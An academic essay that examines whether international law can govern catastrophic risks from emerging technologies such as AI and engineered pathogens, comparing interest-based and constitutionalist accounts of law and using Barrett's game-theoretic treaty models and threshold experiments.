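In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, Wilson (2013) proposed an international regime for bioengineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and artificial intelligence. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he called the chance of a catastrophe relatively low but thought the possible losses justified a treaty. The three technologies did not fit neatly into existing treaties, so countries could develop them more or less as they liked, without practical safeguards.

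Wilson makes a good case that the world as a whole would benefit from safeguards, but some states whose consent matters may not judge themselves better off. Countries without advanced laboratories should be easy to persuade, because they give up little and gain some protection from other people's mistakes. The leading developers, whose signatures matter most, would have to give up more. Wilson expects these technologies to help cure diseases and slow climate change, which gives developers good reason to resist strict limits.

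The proposal does better on the test if we consider its rules individually. A state may readily accept safety standards for work on pathogens that spread easily between people, since an escape would probably kill its own citizens first. A general limit on AI research would require it to give up far more, possibly including a military advantage. A single treaty on all three technologies would let a state accept limits on AI in return for stricter controls on foreign laboratories, but a government that strongly objects to one part might reject the whole treaty. It seems wiser to test each rule separately and combine rules only when doing so wins over a reluctant state.

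Institutions could help governments judge the risks more accurately before they negotiate. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Wilson and Baum (2013) considered giving this work to the UN Environment Programme. The programme had helped set up the international panel on climate science that preceded the climate treaties. But engineered viruses and AI seemed to fall outside the programme's mandate, so they thought a new body might be the best option.

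### Lerner's case for separate states

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the American law professor Lerner (2018) doubts that such a regime is feasible or desirable. He notes that even a global threat affects countries differently. Moderate warming, for instance, might help farmers in Russia and Canada. He expects states to weigh the risks of AI and nanotechnology differently too, because some have much to gain from these technologies. In terms of the usefulness test, he predicts that some states whose consent is necessary will refuse.

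He adds that scientists can do AI research cheaply and in secret, so a treaty would need intrusive inspectors. This described AI better when he wrote than it describes frontier AI now, which requires enormous computing power. The objection remains serious for any technology that a small group can develop in an ordinary laboratory.

Lerner thinks a single global institution would make more mistakes even if states agreed. Its members would tend to adopt the same opinions, and it might spend its resources on the wrong danger. Separate states can try different policies and compare the results. He illustrates the benefit with ten independent teams that each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

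The calculation is right, but it assumes that one success is enough, which may be true of a search for a vaccine. In preventing an accident, one failure may be enough to ruin everyone. If ten countries run separate programmes and each has a 10% chance of releasing a deadly pathogen, the same arithmetic gives a 65% chance of at least one release. Lerner's reasoning therefore favours competition in finding cures and common limits on the work that could cause the disaster, and a treaty can allow both.

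Lerner also argues that governments answerable to voters act more decisively than vague global bodies. He cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and NASA's search for dangerous asteroids. Both show that one state can solve a hard technical problem. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example, though, because it was highly centralized and created a weapon that other states then had to fear.

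His most serious worry is that a global ruler with modern technology, convinced that it was saving humanity, might become a tyrant. This is a strong objection to world government, but a much weaker one to a treaty with narrow duties that national governments can ratify, refuse or leave. The powers of the treaty's inspectors would still need clear limits.

Evidence could help resolve some of the disagreement between Wilson and Lerner. Records of laboratory accidents, and models of how far an escaped pathogen would spread, could show whether one country's failure would endanger the rest. Trial inspections could measure how often inspectors miss hidden work. Governments' spending on safety without a treaty could show how they really assess the risks. Lerner's case for separate programmes depends on their making different mistakes. He admits that engineers with similar training often produce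 similar designs, so investigators could check whether national safety programmes make the same mistakes.

It would also help to know whether international rules have reduced comparable dangers more than separate national rules have, but there is little research to draw on. According to *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, only a handful of studies have examined whether existing international law is fit to deal with global catastrophic risks.

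## Constitutionalist accounts: shared values as the basis of international law

Under the usefulness test, each government decides for itself whether a rule would serve its country. Global constitutionalists, whom d'Aspremont opposes, think that some rules bind governments regardless of that judgment, because those rules protect fundamental values. They compare part of international law to a national constitution, which can stop a parliament from passing a law that most of its members want, though they do not claim that states have signed a world constitution.

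Kleinlein (2012) calls "constitutionalization" a vague concept that many scholars have come to regard as dubious. It is vague partly because constitutionalists disagree about where the constitution is and what it is for.

### Four versions of the claim

Bardo Fassbender, a German international lawyer, argued in 1998 that the UN Charter is already the world's constitution. The Charter creates organs that govern, and the Security Council can order all members to act. Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over duties under any other treaty. Two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Council, can amend the Charter for everyone.

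This version is the easiest to check because it refers to a text. However, Article 103 gives priority to every Charter duty, including a duty to carry out a trade embargo, so the article does not show that the Charter ranks rules by their moral importance. Besson (2018), in *Community Interests in International Law*, cites Article 103 as a hierarchy that does not protect community interests. UN members also consented to the Charter, so someone who thinks states make law to serve their interests can accept most of Fassbender's description.

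Erika de Wet locates the international constitution in a hierarchy of values. Thin quotes her description of "a core value system common to all communities", which many legal structures enforce. For example, a human rights court might enforce one part of it and the Security Council another. De Wet calls this arrangement a *Verfassungskonglomerat*, a conglomerate of constitutions.

Anne Peters argues for a global constitution on the grounds that globalization has weakened national ones. When an international body makes a decision that a national parliament used to make, the national constitution no longer protects citizens against that decision. Peters proposes that international institutions adopt constitutional principles to make up for this loss, which she calls "compensatory constitutionalism". Her argument supports building a global constitution more than it shows that one already exists.

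The Kadi case shows the problem that worries her. A UN committee had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets as the Security Council required. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the measure as it applied to him, because he had no proper chance to defend himself. Wiener, Lang and colleagues begin *Global constitutionalism*, the editorial that launched a journal on the subject, with this case and describe it as a challenge to the Security Council's final authority.

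Mattias Kumm, who co-wrote the editorial, uses constitutional principles to judge whether international law is legitimate. The editorial's subtitle names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In an earlier article, from 2004, Kumm asked more specifically whether states made a rule lawfully, whether the matter needs an international decision, whether the people affected could take part and hold someone to account, and whether the result is reasonable and respects fundamental rights. A rule that states made lawfully still has a weaker claim to obedience if it does badly on the other questions.

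The Kadi case also shows that constitutionalist accounts can conflict. Fassbender's account gives priority to the Security Council's order, while Kumm's principles support the court's refusal to apply it without a fair hearing.

Van Mulligen (2011), in *Global Constitutionalism and the Objective Purport of the International Legal Order*, calls constitutionalism based on shared values "thick" and contrasts it with several thinner approaches. Global administrative law, for example, requires only fair procedures, because its supporters doubt that states agree on substantive values except in very abstract terms. Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish lawyer, treats constitutionalism as a mindset that lawyers and officials bring to their decisions. Van Mulligen objects that we would need further rules to tell which decisions express such a mindset. Thick constitutionalism is the real alternative to an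 interest-based account, since its supporters claim that values are already part of the law.

### Limits on what states may agree to

The best legal evidence for thick constitutionalism is Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which voids any treaty that conflicts with a norm of jus cogens when the parties conclude it. The article defines such a norm as one that "the international community of States as a whole" accepts as allowing no exceptions, and that only a later norm of the same kind can change. Under Article 64, a new norm of jus cogens also ends any existing treaty that conflicts with it.

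Suppose two dictators agree to return each other's exiled opponents to be tortured for information. Both governments gain, so the agreement passes the usefulness test. But Article 53 makes the agreement void because the ban on torture is jus cogens, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012. The two governments' interests cannot explain why it is void.

A defender of the interest-based account could argue that if two powers agree to divide up a neighbour, every other small country has reason to fear that it will be next, and so has an interest in making such treaties void. This explains the rule against treaties of aggression well, but it works much less well for torture, which may not harm foreign governments at all. The rule against treaties that permit torture is therefore good evidence that values have shaped the law.

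But these limits are narrow. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission published a non-exhaustive list of eight such norms. The list covers aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, the basic rules of war, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, torture, and the right of peoples to self-determination. It contains no general rule against endangering humanity with a new technology. States also seldom sign treaties to commit atrocities, and the International Court of Justice has yet to declare a treaty void under Article 53.

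Article 53 refers to what states accept, not to whether these values are objectively true. Mustapha Kamil Yasseen, who chaired the committee that drafted the text, told the conference that acceptance by a very large majority would be enough, so no single state could block a norm. France objected and has never joined the convention. The article therefore supports the claim that most states consider certain standards non-negotiable, which is enough to make them shared values in the sense used here.

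### Standing for states that suffer no harm

In the traditional model of international law, only the injured state can complain when another state breaks a duty. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in 1966, when it dismissed a challenge by Ethiopia and Liberia to South Africa's apartheid rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. The court found that the two countries had not shown a legal right or interest of their own. It said that an interest must "be clothed in legal form" before it can create legal rights and duties.

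Four years later, the Court described the law differently in the Barcelona Traction case. Belgium had sued Spain over the losses of Belgian shareholders in a company registered in Canada. The Court rejected the claim because the right to protect the company belonged to Canada. But it also said that states owe some duties to the international community as a whole, rather than to a particular foreign state. It called these obligations erga omnes and said that all states have a legal interest in them. Its examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

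The Court did not need these remarks to decide the case, and they did not help Belgium. Still, the International Law Commission built on them in 2001. Article 48 of its articles on state responsibility lets any state demand that another state stop breaching a duty owed to the whole international community.

Thin uses the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity to show why it matters whether only injured states can complain about a breach. If a state refuses to share information with another state under the convention, the other state is injured and can complain. But a state that fails to protect an important habitat on its own territory may not injure any particular state, so no state could hold it responsible if only injured states could complain.

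Courts have heard several cases of this kind. In 2012 Belgium won a judgment that Senegal must prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former ruler of Chad accused of torture. In 2014 Australia won a case against Japanese whaling in the Antarctic without having to show that it had suffered harm.

These cases provide weaker evidence of shared values than Article 53 does. Both relied on treaties that the parties had joined, and a state may have a selfish reason to let others sue. If everyone gains from healthy oceans, each government may want as many states as possible to be able to enforce the rules. Daniel Bodansky, whom Thin cites, explains erga omnes obligations partly through global public goods, an explanation that doesn't depend on a common morality. Shared values are needed to explain a claim mainly when the uninjured state has nothing to gain, as when it complains about torture in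 a distant country.

### Community interest and a public legal order

Bruno Simma, a German scholar who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, brought these developments together in his 1994 Hague lectures. He defined community interest as a consensus that international law recognises and protects respect for certain fundamental values as a concern of all states, and that states are not free to decide, alone or by agreement with one another, whether to respect those values.

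Simma's definition includes both values and agreement. A value that most states reject would not count, however important it was. An overlap of national interests would not count either, since states could bargain it away when their interests changed. Hakimi quotes Simma's related view that a community differs from a collection of individuals because it puts common interests before "egoistic" ones.

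Thin goes further and argues that community interest is turning international law into a public legal order. Public law governs a whole community, unlike a private contract, which binds only the people who make it. She looks for four features of public law: a community, rules that apply throughout it, a hierarchy, and duties that do not depend on a particular injured party. Jus cogens provides part of the hierarchy, and obligations erga omnes are duties of the last kind. The Security Council adds some public authority because it can bind states without getting each one's consent again.

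Critics reply that states have no shared language, citizenship or sense of belonging that could make them a public. Thin thinks a legal community is enough to make them one. She treats the international community as a legal fiction to which lawyers attribute interests, much as they do to "the public" in a country.

This answers the objection about social bonds, but if the law creates the community by protecting its interests, we cannot cite the community to explain why states made that law. Thin also acknowledges that international law still has no central court that every state must obey. Apart from jus cogens, she finds little evidence that a rule's validity depends on public-law principles such as transparency, so her account describes a direction of change better than a finished legal order.

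Besson separates community interest from the idea of a constitution. Some community interests are regional, and some have no special rank in law. States can therefore protect a shared concern by treaty without accepting that the world has a constitution.

### Rules for states that refuse

Shared values might also justify binding a state to a rule it rejects. In *Universal International Law* (1993), the American lawyer Jonathan Charney took the view that international law could create uniform rules for every state to deal with global threats. He disagreed with Christopher Stone, who had assumed it could not when writing about global warming.

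Charney began with customary law. In his view, a custom needs acceptance by the community of states, not by every state. Most lawyers recognise an exception for the persistent objector, a state that openly opposes a custom from the time it begins to form. Charney thought this exception gave states little protection in practice. The Soviet Union objected for years when other countries began to allow lawsuits against foreign states over commercial dealings, but its objections did not protect it from the new rule. South Africa rejected the law against apartheid, and other states held it to that law anyway.

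Charney added that states now make much general law in public, at the UN and at large conferences. Nearly all governments can state their views on a proposed rule there, and wide support can make it general law. The Vienna Convention and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea influenced the law for states outside them before they entered into force. States also let institutions decide for them, as when the Security Council responds to aggression or the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts certain flight rules. Charney argued that if states can set up such procedures by treaty, they can adopt similar ones for international law in general.

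The last step is weak because it shows that states could create a general power to legislate, but not that they have. Members of the UN and of the civil aviation organization accepted those organizations' powers when they joined. Guzman would like the law to depend less on consent, but he still describes states' obligations as overwhelmingly based on it. In *Against Consent*, he quotes another scholar who calls the need for consent a "bedrock understanding".

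The persistent objector exception has also survived. In 1951 the International Court of Justice said that a proposed limit on how states enclose their bays could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. The International Law Commission endorsed the exception in 2018 but excluded jus cogens norms from it. South Africa's defeat over apartheid is therefore better evidence that a few fundamental norms bind objectors than that international norms in general do.

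Nuclear weapons are a harder test of Charney's theory. The UN General Assembly had repeatedly declared their use illegal, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice held that these resolutions did not reflect a legal ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. It also found no complete ban in customary law. In 1969 the Court had said that a treaty rule could quickly become general law if support for it was very wide and included the states whose interests it specially affected. For a dangerous technology, those states are likely to include the ones that possess it.

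Charney accepted a similar limit. He called voting majorities "highly suspect" if they do not reflect geopolitical power or the views of the most interested states. He also thought that a norm is not law if it has little or no influence on what states do. Existing law therefore supports his view when nearly all states accept a rule and a few outsiders resist it, but gives it little support when powerful states refuse as a group to limit a technology they value.

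### Whose values count

Even the case for binding a few outsiders depends on the values being shared. Van Mulligen warns constitutionalists against a "Western" account of international law, which other states may come to see as a tool for imposing Western preferences. D'Aspremont shares this worry because of the colonial past.

Besson defends community interests but accepts much of this criticism. Community interests can conflict, as when peace seems to require an amnesty for people whom justice requires courts to try. Reasonable governments will disagree about what to do. She sees a risk of parochialism and hegemony if international courts settle such questions from above.

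Her remedy is to keep state consent. She rejects the common assumption that states consent only out of self-interest. She argues that states exist to serve their people, and people can care about the world as well as themselves. A democracy might join a treaty that protects foreigners because its voters want to protect them. On her view, consent gives each people an equal voice in deciding what the community interest requires, but it does not make a rule right, since a state can consent to do wrong.

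This is a good answer to the charge of imposition, but it leaves constitutionalists with a weaker case against states that refuse. A government that rejects a treaty can say that it is also giving its view of the community interest. Besson does say that states may not use consent to undermine human rights or democracy, and her argument is mainly about democracies, because a dictator's signature does not give the people under his rule a voice.

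Constitutionalists can add that weak states use these values too. In 2019 The Gambia, one of the smallest countries in Africa, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no special harm, but the International Court of Justice rejected the objection in 2022. The charge that values serve the powerful is much stronger against a vague standard that a few governments interpret than against a ban on genocide, which no government openly opposes.

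### Whether interests can explain the same law

D'Aspremont argues that interests can explain the law without global values. Van Mulligen's reply begins by identifying a weakness in the constitutionalist position. Constitutionalists want both to describe the law and to improve it. If they rely only on existing rules, d'Aspremont can explain the same rules by interests. If they argue that the law ought to protect values, critics can call them utopian.

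Van Mulligen thinks constitutionalists need an indirect argument, which philosophers call transcendental. They would start from a practice that everyone accepts and ask what we must suppose for it to make sense. For example, lawyers who say that a treaty to trade slaves would be void do not first check whether it would harm some state's interests. A constitutionalist can argue that the lawyers' reasoning makes sense only if they suppose that some values rank above what states want.

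He reconstructs de Wet's theory as an argument of this kind. Its premises are that the international legal order is becoming more integrated, that legal practice assumes law controls political decisions, and that in such an order this control would be possible only within a conglomerate of constitutions. The conclusion is that we have to believe such a conglomerate exists. The third premise is hard to justify, because states could also control political decisions through ordinary treaties and courts that they set up out of self-interest.

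D'Aspremont can argue in the same way, and van Mulligen reads him as claiming that we need to suppose only interests to make sense of the law. Van Mulligen follows the philosopher Barry Stroud, whose modest version of transcendental argument shows what we must believe without proving that the belief is true. Even if the argument for values succeeds, then, lawyers might need to believe in global values to do their work and still be mistaken.

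Van Mulligen also advises constitutionalists to claim less about what values are. In his view, much legal writing assumes that global values are objective in a very strong sense, existing regardless of what anyone thinks. He suggests an ideal-agent theory, on which, roughly, something has value if a suitably informed and rational agent would value it. This would let us say that a government is wrong about torture without assuming that values exist apart from anyone's reasoning. It would also provide a standard beyond what governments want, which d'Aspremont's theory lacks.

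He presents the theory only as a possible alternative, and it may not end the disagreement but shift it to what an ideal agent would value. Two governments could each describe an ideal agent who agrees with them, one putting individual freedom first and the other social order.

Van Mulligen concludes that the case for values depends on whether we need them to understand legal argument, to explain trends in lawmaking, and to deal with problems such as the division of the law into specialised fields. The answer may well differ between areas of law. For instance, the rule that two governments may not trade slaves, even if both are willing, is very hard to explain without values.

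### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave sceptics another argument. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, broke the ban on aggression, one of the norms that constitutionalists consider most fundamental, and then vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion. If the Charter is a constitution, it lets some of the states most able to break it block its enforcement. The war also makes it hard to share the optimism of Charney, who in 1993 saw a worldwide convergence towards democracy, free markets and human rights, and cited the Security Council's response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as a sign of progress.

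Constitutionalists can reply that a breach does not abolish a norm, just as a murder does not abolish the law against murder. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and five voted against. Russia claimed to be acting in self-defence and accused Ukraine of genocide, rather than claiming a right to conquer it, so the Russian government apparently still saw some use in justifying itself under the common rules.

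This is a good reply to the claim that the norm has disappeared, but it does not show that states act on shared values. Thirty-five states abstained, including China and India. Most of the governments that imposed sanctions were allies or close partners of the United States, and many had their own security reasons to oppose Russia.

Ukraine also brought a case against Russia under the Genocide Convention, and 32 other states intervened to give their interpretations. In 2024 the International Court of Justice ruled that it could not decide whether the invasion was lawful, because the convention did not cover the question and Ukraine had no other basis for bringing Russia before the court. A norm may bind every state even when no court has the power to apply it to a particular state.

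### Communities held together by conflict

Russia's use of legal arguments fits Hakimi's theory that conflict helps hold a community of states together. Constitutionalists think that shared values do this, and their critics usually say that shared interests do. Hakimi thinks both overlook the part that conflict plays. She imagines dozens of loners on an island who have almost nothing to do with one another. They begin to meet once a week to fight over the island's resources. Some lose badly, but they now have a joint project and are recognisably a group. If they appointed a king to decide for them and went back to their separate lives, they would have less conflict and a weaker community.

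Hakimi draws on the political theorist Bernard Yack's reading of Aristotle, in which people form a community by trying to hold one another to general standards, even if they never agree on what the standards should be. She calls legal conflicts "ethical" when they are about what kind of group the members belong to. In her view, jus cogens and obligations erga omnes rarely decide cases, but they matter because they lead states to dispute what the international community stands for.

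Hakimi's theory explains why states keep using such norms while disagreeing about what those norms require. However, interests are still necessary in her account. The islanders attend the meetings because each of them wants a share of the resources. Hakimi also accepts that they need a common practice about when and where to meet, and that some conflicts do great damage to a group.

Later events at the World Trade Organization, one of her main examples, tested Hakimi's theory. The United States, which complained that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers, blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear appeals. Governments kept bringing disputes and arguing about the rules, as Hakimi's theory would suggest. But a state that lost a case could now avoid a binding ruling by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body could not hear.

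## When a shared interest is enough to secure agreement

The members of the World Trade Organization can all gain if everyone obeys its rulings, but each can gain even more if the others obey and it does not. Dangerous technologies create the same difficulty. A proposed rule can pass the usefulness test and still fail, because the test compares a world with the rule to a world without it. A government deciding whether to join, or whether to cheat, instead considers what other states are likely to do and whether its own restraint would leave it better or worse off.

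### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Suppose two neighbouring countries need a common radio frequency for ships in distress. Each would prefer the frequency its own equipment already uses, but both would much rather share one than have rescuers miss a call. They may argue for years about which to choose, but once they have chosen, neither has a reason to change, because a country that switched alone would only cut off its own ships from help. Economists call this a coordination problem, in which each state wants to do its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs.

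Solving some coordination problems also requires trust. Two governments might keep armies on a shared border that neither wants to cross. Both would like to withdraw, but whichever withdrew alone would be exposed to attack. A government that does not trust its neighbour may therefore keep its army in place.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. For example, two countries that fish the same waters might both want smaller catches so that the stock can recover. If one country cuts its catch, the other can take more fish. If one keeps overfishing, the other would gain little by cutting back, because its rival would catch most of the fish it left. Both therefore overfish, and both end up poorer than if they had held back. An agreement solves this problem only if it reduces what each country can expect to gain by cheating.

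### Barrett's self-enforcing treaty

The economist Scott Barrett (1994) argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that an environmental treaty must be self-enforcing because no third party can enforce it. A treaty is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it and no outsider prefers to join. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* adds a third condition, that the members do better than they would without any cooperation.

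Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many states such a treaty can keep as members. To illustrate his model, suppose there are 20 identical states, and each can either restrain itself or not. A state that restrains itself loses 10, but its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. If *z* states restrain themselves, each of them gets 3*z* − 10, and each of the others gets 3*z*.

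In an example with 20 states, a state that restrains itself loses 10, but its restraint benefits every state, including itself, by 3. A state that restrains itself alone therefore has a net loss of 7. If all 20 do it, each gains 3 × 20 − 10 = 50. Every government would prefer this to no restraint, which leaves everyone with 0, so the states have a common interest. But the stable treaty has only 4 members. Each member gains 3 × 4 − 10 = 2, while each of the 16 outsiders gains 12.

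None of the four states leaves, because the treaty would collapse if one did. The remaining three would each get 3 × 3 − 10 = −1 if they continued their restraint, so they would do better to give it up together. The state that left would then get 0 instead of the 2 it got as a member.

A fifth state has no such reason to join, because the four members will carry on without it, since a gain of 2 each is better than 0. The fifth state would get 3 × 5 − 10 = 5 by joining, less than the 12 it gets by staying out. The treaty produces a total gain of 200 across the 20 states, one-fifth of the 1,000 that full cooperation would bring.

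In this model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each state. Here 10 divided by 3 is about 3.3, so the treaty has 4 members. A higher cost produces a larger treaty. If restraint cost 58 instead of 10, all 20 states would join, because if any one left, the other 19 would lose by restraining themselves. But each state would then gain only 2. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can achieve full cooperation among the world's 200 or so countries only when the total gains are small.

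Barrett argues that the 20 states cannot credibly threaten to abandon restraint forever after a single breach. States deal with each other for decades and can punish a cheat later, so no state would gain by cheating if it expected the others to carry out this threat. But after a breach, diplomats could meet and agree to start again, and they would have good reason to, since the punishment would leave every state 50 a year worse off.

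He therefore counts only punishments that the other states would still want to carry out once a state had cheated. For instance, the cheat could make amends by restraining itself for a year while the others do not. With 20 states, the others would each get 3 that year instead of 50, so they would rather forgive the cheat immediately. With four states, which is again the limit, they would each get 3 instead of 2, so they would carry out the punishment.

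Barrett's model assumes that states are identical, which real states are not, and he says little about treaties that require less than full cooperation. The model also does not fit trade agreements, whose members can keep the benefits from outsiders. If only four states could build a dangerous technology, and the costs and benefits were the same as above, all four would restrain themselves. The argument should therefore be a bigger concern for efforts to limit every country's pollution than for efforts to limit a weapon among a few advanced countries.

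### A race between two powers

Agreement is easier when only two states are involved, but it is not guaranteed. Suppose, using invented figures, that two rival powers can each race to develop a dangerous technology or hold back. A power that races alone gains 10, and its rival loses 20. If both race, neither gets ahead, and the competitive gains and losses cancel out. Racing may also cause a catastrophe in which each power would lose 200. The probability of catastrophe is *p* if one power races and 3 percentage points higher if both do.

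| What the powers do | Result if *p* is 10% | Result if *p* is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races alone | Racer −10, rival −40 | Racer +4, rival −26 |
| Both race | −26 each | −12 each |

If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a power that races alone gains 10 from the competition but loses 20 on average from a possible catastrophe (10% of 200), so it ends up at −10. It would do better to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. This is a coordination problem like that of the two armies. If a power expects its rival to race, it will race too, because racing would leave it at −26 and holding back at −40.

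At 3%, the expected loss from a catastrophe falls to 6, and a power that races alone gains 4. Racing is now better whether or not the rival races, so the two powers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get −12 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back.

A ban on racing passes the usefulness test in both cases, since each power prefers mutual restraint to a race. At 3%, however, neither has an incentive to keep the ban once the other has accepted it. Powers can therefore share an interest in an agreement without having an incentive to honour it. With these figures, the threshold is 5%, where the expected loss from racing while the other holds back equals the gain.

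Both governments must also believe that the risk is above 5%, though they don't need to agree on the number. If one put it at 8% and the other at 30%, the bargain could hold. If one put it at 10% and the other at 3%, the more optimistic government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. The worried government can see this, and it would race as well because it would rather get −26 than −40. Since a single optimistic government is enough to ruin the bargain, the beliefs of each government that can build frontier AI are very important to any treaty on it.

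A higher risk also reduces the trust that each side needs. If the risk is 10%, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 58% likely to do the same. At 6%, it would have to be about 88% sure, and at 20% only about 32% sure.

Fear does much less to keep a government out of a race that has already begun. If the rival is already racing, joining adds only 3 points of risk, an expected loss of 6, and avoids a competitive loss of 20. Joining is therefore better by 14, however large *p* is. Even a terrified government might race, because most of the danger would exist whatever it did. In this example, it would stay out only if its own programme added more than 10 points to the risk.

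### Experiments with catastrophe thresholds

Some disasters may occur only when the total of everyone's actions crosses a threshold. Climate scientists worry about tipping points of this kind, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. If states know where the threshold is, a treaty can require exactly enough restraint to stay below it. Each state then knows that its own violation could cause the disaster, which gives it a strong reason to comply.

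Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. When players knew the threshold for catastrophe, the prisoner's dilemma became a coordination problem and cooperation was almost certain. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made no real difference. But when players were unsure where the threshold was, the prisoner's dilemma returned and cooperation collapsed.

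In a follow-up experiment, described in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) measured how much uncertainty it takes to cause this. They divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five versions of the game. Each player could buy and give to the group up to 10 poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to 10 that cost €1 each. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. Players also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could leave owing money.

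Before buying chips, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged individual amounts. Everyone could see the pledges, but nobody had to keep them. A computerized spinning wheel then picked the threshold from a range the players had known from the start.

The theory predicts a sharp break between narrow and wide ranges. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip inside it cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip cuts that chance by only 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75, so a selfish player will not buy it. The break comes at just under 16 chips. The results fit the prediction well.

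| Threshold in chips | What happened to the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 avoided the catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 reduced the risk by 7 percent | 18% |

The groups with a threshold between 140 and 160 failed even though they still had a strong common interest in cooperating. If every player had given 16 chips, each would have gone home with €32, twice what they would have had if nobody had given any.

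The results are less clear when uncertainty about the threshold is small. Only four of the ten groups that knew the threshold lay between 145 and 155 made themselves completely safe, compared with eight of the ten that knew it exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg found no statistically significant difference between the two versions, but a test with ten groups in each could easily miss a real difference.

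*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later paper, reports that players cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know exactly where, than when the damage grows gradually. However, the increase in cooperation is often too small to keep the group safe.

The strongest evidence is the comparison between versions of the game. Similar students behaved very differently when only the range changed, so youth or inexperience alone cannot explain their sensitivity to uncertainty. But because the players were students, the experiment doesn't show that governments would respond in the same way, and its success rates are not forecasts for real negotiations.

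States have some advantages over the students. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect each other's facilities and punish cheats, whereas the students made one anonymous decision that counted. But the students were equals, and none of them became safer or more powerful when another lost money. They also knew the exact range of possible thresholds, while governments may disagree about whether a threshold exists. And how students act when they could lose €15 is weak evidence of how leaders would act if they thought their country might not survive.

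The experiments should make us cautious about treaties that rest on a vague fear of disaster. Nobody knows, for instance, how many laboratories could work on an engineered pathogen before one released it. Better research might narrow the uncertainty, but Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a tipping point can be misleading or come too late. They argue that where the uncertainty stays large, fear of the threshold is not enough, and states need to create penalties of their own.

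### Changing what each state stands to gain

A treaty can change incentives through terms such as trade restrictions, side payments and rules on minimum participation, which Barrett (2005) covers in *The theory of international environmental agreements*. Weapons treaties also depend heavily on verification, which means checking that the parties do what they promised.

Verification helps most directly when states want to cooperate but don't trust each other. In the two-power race at 10%, inspectors only have to make each side more than about 58% confident in the other. At 3%, a power will want to race even if it fully trusts its rival. Verification can still help if it lets the rival respond quickly. Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme a quarter of the way through the race, and the other power then starts one too. If gains and risks build up evenly over time, the cheat gets a quarter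 of +4 and three-quarters of −12, or −8 altogether, which is worse than if it had held back.

Whether a shared interest is enough depends on whether each side could catch up if the other cheated. If a short lead gives one side a decisive advantage, inspectors have to find a banned programme almost as soon as it starts. Inspections may also expose military or commercial secrets, because inspectors need enough access to detect cheating.

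Trade penalties reduce the gain from racing or from staying out of a treaty. In the race at 3%, a penalty above 4 makes racing alone unprofitable. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, but a power that expects its rival to race will still race. A penalty above 14 would make holding back the better choice for a power whatever its rival does. In Barrett's 20-state example, an outsider saves 7 by staying out, so a penalty of 8 would lead it to join.

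States that impose a trade penalty usually lose trade themselves, so they may not carry it out. Their threat is more believable when the trade matters much more to the target than to them. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with non-members, and that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable way to deter free riding.

Side payments can also bring in a reluctant state, but they can give the states that pay a reason to leave. When a fifth state joins the four-member treaty, each existing member gains 3. If each of the four pays the newcomer 2, the newcomer gets 5 + 8 = 13, up from the 12 it had outside, and each of the others gets 5 − 2 = 3, up from 2. But one of the original members could then leave and get 12 instead of 3, because the other four would still find restraint worthwhile. The payments work only if the members can commit themselves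 to staying.

A minimum-participation clause that required all 20 states to ratify before their treaty took effect would secure agreement only if each state believed the others would keep to it. Each would then face a choice between 50 and 0, and would join. But if 19 had ratified and one refused, the 19 could gain 47 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the state that refused would gain 57. A state that expects the others to do this will refuse.

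The clause therefore deters free riding only when the other states would actually abandon the treaty if one state stayed out. This is more likely for rivals in an arms race than for states cutting pollution, because restraint may be dangerous while a competitor remains free to build. Most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require. Barrett infers from this that the clauses usually help states to coordinate and do little to deter free riders.

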